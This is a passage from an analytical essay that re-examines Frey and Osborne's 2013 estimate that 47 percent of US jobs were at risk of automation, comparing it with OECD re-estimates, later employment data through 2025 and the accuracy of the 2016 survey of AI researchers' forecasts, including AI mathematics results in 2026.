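The evidence is that one half of the labels predicted the other half. The same group wrote both halves, so the test could not show how other people would have labelled the occupations.

The classifier then scored all 702 occupations, including the 70 it was trained on, and its scores did not always match the labels. The accuracy figures Walsh reports imply that it classified 7 of the 37 occupations labelled automatable as safe and 2 of the 33 others as at risk. Frey and Osborne welcomed such differences as corrections of probable mistakes in the labels.

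Some of the scores are hard to defend. Brandes and Wattenhofer split each occupation's score among its tasks, assuming that similar tasks in different jobs should be about equally automatable. They then left out one job at a time and estimated its score from related tasks in other jobs. For more than half of the jobs, the estimate was within 20 percentage points of the original score. But the score for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96 percent to 9 percent, and after reading the job's tasks, they preferred their own figure. They also noticed that computer programmers had a score of 48 percent and developers of software applications only 4 percent, although the two jobs share many tasks.

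### From scores to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its score was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. They then added up the 2010 jobs in each group and found 47 percent of employment at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. Under this rule, raising an occupation's score from 0.69 to 0.71 adds all of its workers to the high-risk total.

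Coelli and Borland recalculated the share at risk with other cut-offs and with two simpler models that they fitted to the same 70 labels. Their figure at the 0.7 cut-off is 48.2 percent because they left out the self-employed.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's scores | Simple logistic model | Logistic model with extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
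| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

With the original scores, the share of jobs at risk falls from 64 percent at a cut-off of 0.5 to 31 percent at 0.9. The choice of model also affects the share, especially at high cut-offs. With the same labels and a cut-off of 0.9, it can be 31 or 51 percent depending on the model. The method gives no reason to prefer a cut-off of 0.7 to 0.6 or 0.8, so even if every label was correct, the headline figure should have been a range of perhaps 40 to 60 percent.

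### The score as a timeline

Frey and Osborne say that they are not trying to forecast how the mix of occupations will change. Shortly afterwards, they write that readers can treat the scores as "a rough timeline", with computers likely to replace the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon". They base their prediction of two waves of automation, with a plateau in between, on this reading. The disclaimer limits the study to capability, but treating the scores as a timeline makes it a deployment forecast, and arguably a job-effect forecast too.

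The method gives little support for the timeline. A score is the model's estimated probability that an occupation belongs with the occupations labelled 1, and it does not measure how soon automation will happen. Similarly, a 90 percent chance of rain tomorrow does not mean the rain will start earlier than if the chance were 60 percent. The clearest cases for automation may also tend to come first, but Frey and Osborne offer no evidence for this, and the labelling question was not about timing.

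The plateau is even more doubtful. It corresponds to the shortage of occupations with middling scores, which Coelli and Borland think is probably a by-product of the model. Such a classifier, trained on yes-or-no labels that split almost evenly, tends to push scores towards 0 and 1. If they are right, the shortage is not evidence of a pause in the progress of robotics.

### The same occupations, judged by other people

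In early 2017 Walsh, an AI researcher, asked three larger groups which of the same 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The groups were 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes news and expert opinion from universities. His results table includes 473 of the readers.

On average, the robotics experts picked 29.0 of the 70 occupations, the AI experts 31.1 and the readers 36.5. The Oxford group had originally picked 37, which is close to the readers' average and well above that of either group of experts. The readers were interested members of the public who had come to the survey through an article that discussed Frey and Osborne's report, which may have influenced them.

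Coelli and Borland suspect that technology experts naturally overestimate the effects of technology. Walsh's results fit that explanation poorly, since his experts were more cautious than the readers. Experts also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of more than ten occupations in both groups, so a small workshop could easily have produced a count well above or below 37. People who expected machines to match humans at most professions sooner also tended to pick more occupations, so the labels may partly reflect how optimistic the labellers were about AI in general.

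Walsh reports how many occupations each group picked but not which ones, and two people can both pick 30 while disagreeing about half of them. He also did not retrain the classifier on the new answers. His survey suggests that specialists would have produced a figure lower than 47 percent, but it does not show how much lower.

### How the same scores became 9 percent and 14 percent

Researchers soon applied Frey and Osborne's approach to other countries. The Dais (2023), a Canadian policy institute, puts nearly 42 percent of Canada's employed workforce at high risk, and an estimate for Germany was 59 percent. Researchers who reuse the scores this way assume that an occupation involves the same work in every country.

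The best-known challenge came from a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that machines take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report what they do in their jobs.

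In a 2016 OECD paper, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn attached Frey and Osborne's scores to the American workers in a survey. The survey gave only broad occupational groups, each containing several of the original occupations, so they gave every worker all the scores that might apply. They then fitted a model that predicted the score from the worker's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They gave more weight to the candidate scores closest to the prediction and refitted the model, repeating this until the weights stopped changing. The share of workers with a predicted score of at least 70 percent was 9 percent in the United States. It also averaged 9 percent across 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria and Germany.

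Arntz and her colleagues attribute the drop to the hard-to-automate tasks inside supposedly high-risk jobs. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks have a risk score of 98 percent, but only 24 percent of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, who score 92 percent, the figure is 4 percent. These examples show that people in such jobs deal with other people, but not that employers would still need that contact once software kept the books or customers bought online.

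Two years later Nedelkoska and Quintini, also working for the OECD, tried to stay closer to the original method in *Automation, skills use and training*. According to Quintini's conference slides of the same title (2019), they used Canadian workers, for whom the survey had much finer occupation codes, found the occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled, and related the labels to survey questions that resembled the original bottlenecks. They then applied the result to workers in other countries. About 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries, held by more than 66 million people, had a risk above 70 percent, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

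Many people took these lower figures as proof that Frey and Osborne had overlooked the variety of work within occupations. Coelli and Borland instead think the 9 percent mostly reflects the survey's 39 broad occupational groups and limited list of tasks, which blur the differences between occupations.

For example, suppose a broad group contains two occupations of equal size, one with a score of 0.95 and the other with 0.25, and everyone within each occupation does identical work. Frey and Osborne's method counts half of these workers as high-risk, because only the first occupation is above the cut-off of 0.7. If the survey does not distinguish the two occupations, the model predicts about 0.6 for everyone. The high-risk share then falls from 50 percent to zero, even though the average risk is the same and the work does not vary within either occupation.

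Stephany and Lorenz also doubt that variety within occupations explains the gap, but they attribute it to the type of model. They linked their Austrian experts' opinions to data on individual workers' tasks. When they used yes-or-no labels, the scores clustered at both ends of the scale and many workers counted as high-risk. When they used the average of the experts' answers, which can be any fraction, most scores moved towards the middle and few workers scored above 70 percent. Both analyses took account of individual tasks, so doing so cannot explain why their results differed. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed between the two.

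Their comparison is imperfect because the second analysis also covered about twice as many workers. Nedelkoska and Quintini used finer occupation codes than Arntz and her colleagues and started from the original yes-or-no labels, but they still got only 14 percent, so neither explanation seems to account for the whole gap. Still, both objections make it unsafe to treat the fall from 47 to 9 percent as a measure of how much human work Frey and Osborne had missed. The lower OECD estimates also depend on the Oxford group's labels, so they are affected too if the group was wrong about accountants or surveyors.

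The OECD study *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022) avoided all-or-nothing labels by looking separately at the skills and abilities each job requires. It found that even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27 percent of these were highly automatable. Under the 2013 workshop's standard, which required every task to be automatable, those occupations would presumably have got a 0.

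## Checking the risk scores against employment

Other researchers doubted the hand labels behind Frey and Osborne's scores, but the scores could still be useful for predicting changes in employment. For that, high-scoring occupations would have to have shrunk since 2013, or at least grown more slowly than the rest, and the scores would have to have predicted this better than simpler methods did. In the United States, high-risk occupations kept growing for the first five years, a little more slowly than the others, and an economists' rule from 2003 predicted the difference at least as well as the scores did.

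### The first five years in the United States

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with the change in employment in 701 occupations from 2013, when Frey and Osborne's working paper came out, to 2018. Employment in high-risk occupations, those with a score of at least 0.7, grew by about 7.4 percent. In all the others it grew by 10.9 percent, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Part of the growth in the high-risk group came from an occupation that Frey and Osborne badly misjudged, personal care aides, who look after people at home. The number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million. Without them, the high-risk group would have grown by roughly 6 percent.

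Sorting occupations into two groups treats a score of 0.71 like a score of 0.99, so Coelli and Borland also ran a regression on the full scores. They fitted a straight line relating each occupation's employment growth to its score, giving larger occupations more weight. The line fell from 13.0 percent growth at a score of 0 to 6.4 percent at a score of 1, a slope of −6.59 percentage points. If the scores had nothing to do with growth, a slope that steep would turn up about 6 times in 1,000 (p = 0.006). Occupations with higher risk scores therefore tended to grow more slowly, as the forecast implied, but the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

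As a baseline, Coelli and Borland then sorted the occupations into the four groups of the 2003 theory (routine or nonroutine, thinking or manual) and measured whether high-scoring occupations had grown more slowly than low-scoring ones in the same group. The slope shrank to −2.69, and chance alone would produce a slope that large about one time in three. The four groups alone accounted for 8.2 percent of the variation, and adding the scores raised this to 8.4 percent. Over the longer period from 2010 to 2018, the slope within groups was slightly positive, meaning that higher-scoring occupations tended to grow slightly faster, the opposite of what the scores imply.

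The risk scores added so little because they mostly duplicated information already in the occupation groups. In 2013, high-risk occupations made up 81 percent of employment in routine office and sales work, compared with 12 percent in nonroutine thinking work.

The margin of error around −2.69 runs from about −8 to +3, so the scores may have added a little that the test was too weak to detect. The rule that outperformed the model, which was trained on nine job characteristics, was also more or less the observation that clerical and sales employment had almost stopped growing. Routine manual work grew by about 11 percent, nearly as fast as nonroutine work, and only routine office and sales work lagged, with growth of just over 1 percent. (Coelli and Borland put bus and taxi drivers in the routine manual group, although the 2003 paper had used truck driving as an example of nonroutine work.)

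Coelli and Borland also tested one of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. They divided employment into thirds by how much dexterity and work in awkward spaces the occupations require. Employment in the third that required the least grew 6.3 points less than in the middle third, as the bottleneck theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, the risk scores were higher on average for jobs that need more dexterity. Frey and Osborne might have done better by relying on their theory rather than their labels, but the evidence is weak, because employment in the third that required the most did not grow faster than in the middle third.

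### Official projections as the rival forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections for each occupation, and Frey and Osborne argued that these lag behind technology. Evidence from the 27 occupations in the Bureau's 2022 review partly supports both the projections and this criticism. Total employment in those occupations grew almost exactly as projected between 2008 and 2018, but only because two large errors cancelled out.

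The Bureau of Labor Statistics had divided the occupations by the kind of technology likely to affect them. Ten, including janitors, truck drivers and interpreters, were exposed mainly to newer robots and AI. The Bureau projected growth of 8.7 percent for these, but they grew by 13.9 percent, about twice as fast as all jobs. The other seventeen, including cashiers, programmers and telemarketers, had also been exposed to older computing such as websites and office software. The Bureau projected growth of 7.1 percent for them, but they grew by only 2.7 percent. Telemarketer jobs fell by 51 percent rather than the projected 11 percent, and ticket agent jobs fell by about 20 percent rather than rising by 8 percent. So Frey and Osborne were right that the projections lagged behind technology, but the technology was mostly the older kind.

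The official projections were much closer than the risk scores on the overall scale of job losses. The Bureau's review read Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as a forecast of job losses over two decades. On that reading, employment would have to fall by about 27 percent per decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of the jobs, lost a quarter or more of their employment per decade. *Employment by occupation*, the official table available when Frey and Osborne were writing, projected an increase from 143.1 million jobs in 2010 to 163.5 million in 2020, and the total had reached 162.8 million by 2019.

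Michael Handel, who wrote the Bureau's review, later extended the comparison past the pandemic. *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026) compares both the predictions of mass job loss and the official projections with employment from 2010 to 2023. Handel concluded that the evidence strongly supports the projections of gradual change and shows little sign of a technology-driven break from earlier trends. This counts against the idea that half of all jobs would soon disappear, but it doesn't settle whether the scores put occupations in the right order, because a ranking can be correct even if every occupation grows.

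### Results from other countries

A later set of scores seems to match employment growth better in international data. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, an OECD paper by Georgieff and Milanez, covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. It uses OECD estimates by Nedelkoska and Quintini, which combine Frey and Osborne's labels with a survey of workers' tasks. Employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and by 18 percent in low-risk ones, a much wider gap than Coelli and Borland found in the United States with Frey and Osborne's original scores. The period ends before the pandemic, which makes the figures easier to interpret.

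A gap between two groups doesn't show what caused it, however. If high-risk jobs abroad were also mostly routine office jobs, the 2003 rule would predict much the same gap. The pattern was reversed for whole countries. Total employment rose in all of them, and it rose more in those that had faced higher automation risk in 2012. National growth depends on so many other things that this is weak evidence about automation, but it makes it hard to argue that a country with many high-risk jobs was heading for a shortage of work.

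### From 2019 to 2024

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the scores with US employment in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024, the years when chatbots arrived. Average employment fell by 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones.

These are simple averages, in which a tiny occupation counts as much as a huge one. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131 percent, to fewer than 4,000 people nationwide in 2025, and without them the high-risk average falls to about −6 percent. Similarly, the low-risk average gets a large boost from prosthodontists, dentists who specialise in replacing teeth, whose number rose by 55 percent, to 870. Medians are less sensitive to such cases. The median change was −3.5 percent for high-risk occupations,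 −7.5 percent for moderate-risk ones and +0.5 percent for low-risk ones.

The choice of occupations may matter too. Broady and colleagues took them from a Microsoft study that listed the 40 occupations where the company's Copilot chatbot seemed most useful and the 40 where it seemed least useful, so occupations in between are missing.

The rank correlation across all 70 occupations is 0.23, where 1 would mean that the lowest-scoring occupations grew most, exactly in order. A random ordering would do at least that well about 3 times in 100. The scores therefore probably contained some information about the order of employment growth, but not much. Coelli and Borland found the same for the earlier period.

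### A worked example with six occupations

A smaller example shows how the scores can fail and how they compare with the official projections. Ten occupations appear in both the Bureau's review and the Chicago study. The table shows the six that had the most jobs in 2019, to avoid cherry-picking. Rank 1 is the occupation with the highest growth, whether expected or actual.

| Occupation | Risk score | Projected growth, 2019–29 | Actual growth, 2019–24 | Rank by score | Rank by projection | Actual rank |
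|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 | 7.2% | 15% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | −2.0% | −7% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Personal financial advisors | 0.58 | 4.4% | 29% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | −0.3% | −8% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Forklift and other industrial truck operators | 0.93 | 2.8% | 28% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.97 | 1.1% | −3% | 6 | 4 | 4 |

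For the risk scores, the differences between predicted and actual rank are 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2. Their squares add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 34) / (6 × 35) = 0.03, about what random guessing would give. For the official projections, the squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77.

Forklift operators accounted for much of the mismatch between the risk scores and employment. They had one of the highest scores, but their number rose by 28 percent. The number of customer service representatives, who had a middling score, fell.

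The comparison favors the projections, partly because the Bureau made them with data up to 2019, which gave it six more years of evidence than Frey and Osborne had. It also covers only six occupations. With all ten, the correlation is 0.13 for the scores and 0.38 for the projections. The scores do better partly because the other four include telemarketers, which had the highest score of the ten and the steepest fall. The projections do worse mainly because of interpreters and translators. The Bureau expected their number to grow by 20 percent over the decade, but by 2024 it had fallen by 9 percent. It had risen by nearly half between 2008 and 2018.

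### Clerical and sales work since 2023

By the middle of 2026, the economist Gad Levanon had analysed the federal occupation data for 2025 and reported that clerical and sales occupations were "breaking sharply downward" while many professional ones were growing faster. Frey and Osborne had given most office and sales jobs high scores, so perhaps their ranking was becoming accurate, ten years late.

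Levanon compared each occupation's growth with the average growth of the industries that employ it. This separates an occupation that is shrinking from one that merely belongs to a shrinking industry. By this measure, employment of customer service representatives went from growing by 3.2 percent a year in 2015–19 to shrinking by 4.2 percent a year in 2023–25. The wider group of information and record clerks went from +0.8 to −4.4 percent. But the number of general office clerks hardly changed, and the number of secretaries, which had been declining, began to grow slightly.

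The official tables confirm the clerical decline but make it look less steep. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 18.5 million office and administrative jobs in May 2023, or 12.2 percent of all employment (*18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023*, 2024), and 17.75 million in May 2025, or 11.4 percent (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). That is a fall of about 4 percent in two years, while total employment grew by over 2 percent. Levanon puts the decline in clerical work at about 5 percent a year, but his sample covers less than half of employment and he measures growth relative to the average job.

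Levanon's claim about sales is harder to see in the totals. Sales occupations made up 8.7 percent of employment in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 8.6 percent a year later. He found declines in particular jobs, especially sales representatives who sell to other businesses. Shop work has shrunk over a longer period. About 10 percent fewer people worked as cashiers and 7 percent fewer as retail salespeople in 2025 than in 2009, although total employment grew by 19 percent.

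All these figures rely partly on old data. The May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of a survey of employers, the earliest from November 2022. The Bureau adjusts the data for each workplace's recent size, but its information on which jobs people do there can be up to three years old. As Levanon points out, the data contain little from 2025 and nothing from 2026, when companies were adopting AI faster.

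Telemarketers, with a score of 0.99, are the scores' best-known success. *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted 461,890 of them. The number fell to 258,060 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, to 117,610 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2020, and to 58,430 in May 2025. The average annual decline was about 5 percent in the first period, 8 percent in the second, and 13 percent in the third. Extending the trend of the 2000s would have predicted the decline without a risk score, but not the acceleration. Technology may have caused the acceleration, but the counts don't show whether the cause was AI, call blocking, or companies moving the work abroad.

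The decline in clerical jobs supports the risk scores and the 2003 rule equally, because both predicted that routine office work would shrink. Only the jobs on which they disagree can show which forecast is better.

The thirteen nonroutine thinking occupations that the Oxford workshop labelled fully automatable, such as accountants and loan officers, are a good test. Twelve of them have official counts in both the May 2025 table and the Department of Labor's *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. Employment in these twelve grew by 13 percent overall, while all employment grew by 6 percent. The number of accountants and auditors rose from 1.28 million to 1.45 million. Market research analysts grew fastest of the larger occupations, but the other eleven together still grew by 7 percent. Four of the twelve shrank, including loan officers, by 11 percent, and electrical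 drafters, by 26 percent. Statisticians changed some occupation definitions over this period, so small differences mean little.

The scores were more accurate within computing, where programmers had a much higher risk score than application developers. Between 2019 and 2025 the number of programmers fell by 54 percent, while the number of software developers and testers rose by a third. Part of this shift is relabelling, since employers increasingly call the same work "development".

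Levanon thinks the deciding factor is "codifiability", meaning how completely someone can specify a job's output and check it without human judgment. This explains why translators are now losing jobs even though translation is skilled and nonroutine. But he came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and he concedes this about his account of why secretaries escaped the decline. His predictions will be a better test. He expects employment of claims adjusters and cost estimators, both on the workshop's list of thirteen, to begin falling within two to three years. If it does, some of the 2013 labels will start to look early instead of wrong.

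White-collar hiring slowed generally in the same years, and several of the declines began before large language models, so he thinks AI is probably speeding up automation that was already under way.

### Do newer scores do better?

Researchers have since built measures of exposure, which estimate how far AI can do or assist with an occupation's tasks, but not whether it will replace the worker. These haven't predicted job losses well either. Levanon compared two widely used measures with employment growth in 29 groups of white-collar occupations from 2023 to 2025. The correlations were +0.28 and +0.05, but they should have been clearly negative if exposed jobs were disappearing. In the Chicago study, total employment from 2019 to 2024 rose by 4 percent in the occupations where Copilot was most applicable and fell by 1 percent where it was least applicable.

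Earlier data from Europe show something similar. Economic Policy's *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated* describes research showing that, across 16 countries, occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment during the 2010s. In Australia, by contrast, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6 percent between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5 percent in the least exposed fifth, according to DEWR, the federal employment department. DEWR measured exposure to automation by generative AI specifically, which may be why its result looks more like displacement. Even so, it found no broad upheaval, and outcomes for young workers had mostly held up.

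### The defence: feasibility, and a deadline in 2033

Defenders of the scores reply that Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do "from a technological capabilities point of view", not how many jobs would disappear. They add that the "decade or two" in the forecast, counted from 2013, lasts until 2033.

The first reply is fair but limited, and Coelli and Borland designed their test with it in mind. They required only that the scores help explain which occupations grew more slowly, not that employment fall by 47 percent or even fall at all. This assumes that technology is an important influence on employment. When the scores add nothing, either they may be wrong about what machines can do, or they may be right and capability may have had little effect on jobs within five years. Employment figures alone can't show which. That would require checking whether a machine can now do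 each task in a high-scoring occupation.

If the risk scores are only about feasibility, employment can't count for or against them. Anyone who dismisses the growth in accountants for this reason also has to give up the decline in telemarketers as evidence. Frey and Osborne weakened this defence when they offered the scores as a rough timeline for replacement. Even if the timeline is early or late, the predicted order should begin to show before the end, and after eleven or twelve years the match between the scores and employment is still weak.

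The second reply depends on which end of the range one uses. The forecast of large job losses failed at the early end, 2023, as Handel's comparison shows, but it remains open at the late end, 2033. High-risk employment grew by 7.4 percent up to 2018. If it then stayed level until 2025, it would have to fall by about 9 percent a year for eight years to reach half its 2013 level by 2033. Clerical employment has recently been falling by about 2 percent a year, which would leave it 15 percent smaller in 2033 than in 2025.

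The rate of job loss could rise a good deal, because AI is improving quickly and the latest counts miss most of its recent adoption. Telemarketing employment has fallen by 13 percent a year. But high-risk employment also includes cooks, cashiers, roofers and forklift operators, and most of these occupations would have to shrink too for high-risk employment as a whole to fall quickly.

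## Scoring the 2016 survey of AI researchers

Frey and Osborne's risk scores had no dates, so employment figures could test little more than their ranking. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates and probabilities for tasks defined clearly enough to check later. By early 2023, their forecasts looked impressively accurate about the overall pace of AI. They were much less accurate about which tasks would come first, and by the end of 2026 AI was producing mathematics that the researchers had expected around mid-century.

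### How the researchers gave their answers

Grace and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them replied in May and June 2016. Each person got four of the questionnaire's 32 milestones at random, so some dates are based on only a few dozen answers. Each milestone had a set standard, so folding laundry, for example, meant folding it as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. Separate questions covered four whole occupations and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", according to the *2016 ESPAI questions printout* from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey. The answers about both milestones and occupations were therefore capability forecasts.

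Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers. They then averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent as the pooled date. Because this method averages probabilities instead of dates, a minority who think a task is almost impossible can make the pooled date much later.

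The table compares the pooled dates with the simple medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which reports the two halves of the sample separately.

| Task or job | Pooled date for a 50% chance | Median date, from those asked for dates | Median chance by 2066, from those asked for chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2023 | 94.5% |
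| Writing a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | 2023 | 90% |
| Truck driver (job) | 2027 | 2026 | 95% |
| Retail salesperson (job) | 2031 | 2029 | 91.5% |
| Writing a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | 2046 | 62.5% |
| Surgeon (job) | 2053 | 2046 | 50% |
| Proving publishable mathematical theorems | 2059 | 2066 | 40% |
| AI researcher (job) | 2096 to 2140, by region | 2066 | 10% |
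| All jobs | 2138 | 2106 | 3% |

The two halves should agree, because they were answering the same question in different forms. They roughly agree about truck driving but are far apart on AI research. People asked for a date gave an even chance of automating the job by 2066, while people asked for a probability put the chance by then at 10 percent. The dates for "all jobs" are odd too. Other respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, 77 years sooner. About two-thirds of the respondents said they had given at least moderate thought to when such machines would arrive, yet the way the question was put still moved the answers by decades.

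AI Impacts warns against concluding from the table that respondents thought AI research much harder than mathematics, because the mathematics question was about one task and the AI question was about everything a researcher does. A whole job should always be automated later than a task within it.

### Nine expected, ten achieved

Levermore scored the 32 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Since "feasible" meant achievable within a year, he compared the results with the forecasts for 5.5 years, using only answers from people who had named dates. He estimated that they expected about 9 milestones to be met by then, and he judged that AI had met 10, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 15.

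The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been worse if every date had been later or sooner by a factor of 1.5, so the respondents had the general pace about right. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts randomly once, which gave a score of 0.31, and he took this as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would move fastest.

His table of rulings contains enough information to test that second conclusion further. The last two rows below are new calculations from it.

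| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The respondents' own | 0.21 |
| Every date later by a factor of 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Every date sooner by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Levermore's single shuffle | 0.31 |
| Average of all possible shuffles | 0.27 |
| The same 29% chance for every task | 0.22 |

Levermore's shuffle scored worse than most. The average shuffle scores 0.27, and about one in nine does at least as well as the respondents did. The flat forecast is harder for them to beat. Drawing straight lines between the answers, instead of rounding down as Levermore did, gives an average chance of 29 percent per task at 5.5 years. Giving that figure for every task would have scored 0.22, the same as the respondents' own forecasts score by this method. Their opinions about individual tasks therefore added practically no accuracy beyond their opinion about the total.

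The total came out right because errors in two groups of tasks cancelled out. Ten of the milestones were games or physical tasks for robots. The straight-line forecasts implied about four successes among them, but AI achieved only one, at poker. The other 22 mostly involved language, images, coding and science. The forecasts implied about five successes in that group, and AI achieved nine. Errors in the official employment projections for 27 occupations cancelled out in much the same way.

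### The rulings people disputed

Levermore called his judgements "a little subjective", and he changed two of them within days of publishing, after a reader who was scoring the same survey objected. The first concerned StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game. The milestone required AI to beat the best human players at least half the time while seeing only a video of the screen. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten many professionals, but it had beaten the champion Serral only when he played under heavy restrictions, so Levermore changed his ruling from met to not met. Another reader thought this was too strict. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and an unrestricted version might well have won. Arguably, "feasible" requires no more than that.

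The second change went the other way. The milestone was to explain a machine's moves, in any game it plays well, in a way that a layman finds concise and complete. Levermore played Scrabble against ChatGPT, asked it to explain its moves, and decided that it passed. This seems generous, because a chatbot can give a fluent reason for a move that has little to do with how the program chose it.

These two changes left the total at ten but raised the Brier score from 0.19, the figure he first published, to 0.21. All of the increase comes from the ruling on explanations. The rounded forecast for StarCraft was 50 percent, so its penalty is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The forecast for explanations was 10 percent, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, that increase of 0.80 adds 0.025 to the Brier score.

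School essays were another close case. A history teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less, and Levermore ruled the milestone not met. Shortly afterwards he agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had passed, but too late for his cut-off. Scott Alexander scored the same survey in a magazine essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*, and counted the milestone as met in 2023, exactly the median date given by respondents who were asked for dates. He found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Angry Birds was the only one outside the respondents' 90 percent range. They had been 90 percent sure that AI would beat the best humans at the mobile game by 2022.

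Alexander counted 11 of the 32 milestones as met, one more than Levermore did. Survey respondents who were asked for probabilities gave answers implying that about 13 would be met by mid-2026, ten years after the survey, while the answers of those asked for dates implied about 18. Adding the mathematics competition discussed below to Alexander's list gives at least 12, and probably more, because nobody has re-judged the other milestones to the same standard. The total is therefore still compatible with the forecasts, although the two forecasts now differ by five milestones.

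### Mathematics arrived decades early

The largest errors were in the tasks that the respondents thought hardest. One was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The pooled forecast for this was 2050. About 25 years before that date, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90.

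Research mathematics followed within a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving a basic kind of logic puzzle must take exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. It came with a proof that a computer could check, and Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published its own refutation, whose core algorithm an internal model had found with no human input. In December Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A model had found the argument and proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an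 artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

Whether this meets the 2016 milestone depends on how strictly one reads it. The milestone required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". The results of late 2026 are easily good enough for top journals, and several came within two months. But they answered famous questions that people had posed, so they do not show that AI can come up with theorems worth proving, and a strict scorer would leave the milestone open. If the ability to prove theorems is what mainly matters, the milestone was met 33 years early. This reading seems better because it is closer to what the respondents thought was so difficult.

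The respondents did not rule out AI reaching the Putnam and theorem milestones this early. Those asked for probabilities gave each a 5 percent chance within ten years, and some of a good forecaster's 5 percent events should happen. The two successes also share a cause, so they count as less than two separate surprises. The forecasts in the next big survey are harder to excuse. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put similar questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023, when GPT-4 was already on the market. The respondents still expected publishable theorems to take 22 years, and solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help to take 27. AI solved the invariant subspace problem, which fits that description, in three years.

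By late November 2026, one Millennium problem was also half solved. OpenAI's AI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

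Coding moved almost as quickly, but the scoring understates its progress. The 2016 milestone was to write simple, readable Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, and the median forecast was 2026. Alexander counts it as met in 2021, only five years early, but by 2026 AI could do far more than the milestone required. The programmer Jarred Sumner was using Claude to translate a project of about 535,000 lines from one language to another, which took 11 days with one engineer supervising (Sumner, July 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

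### AI research is partly automated

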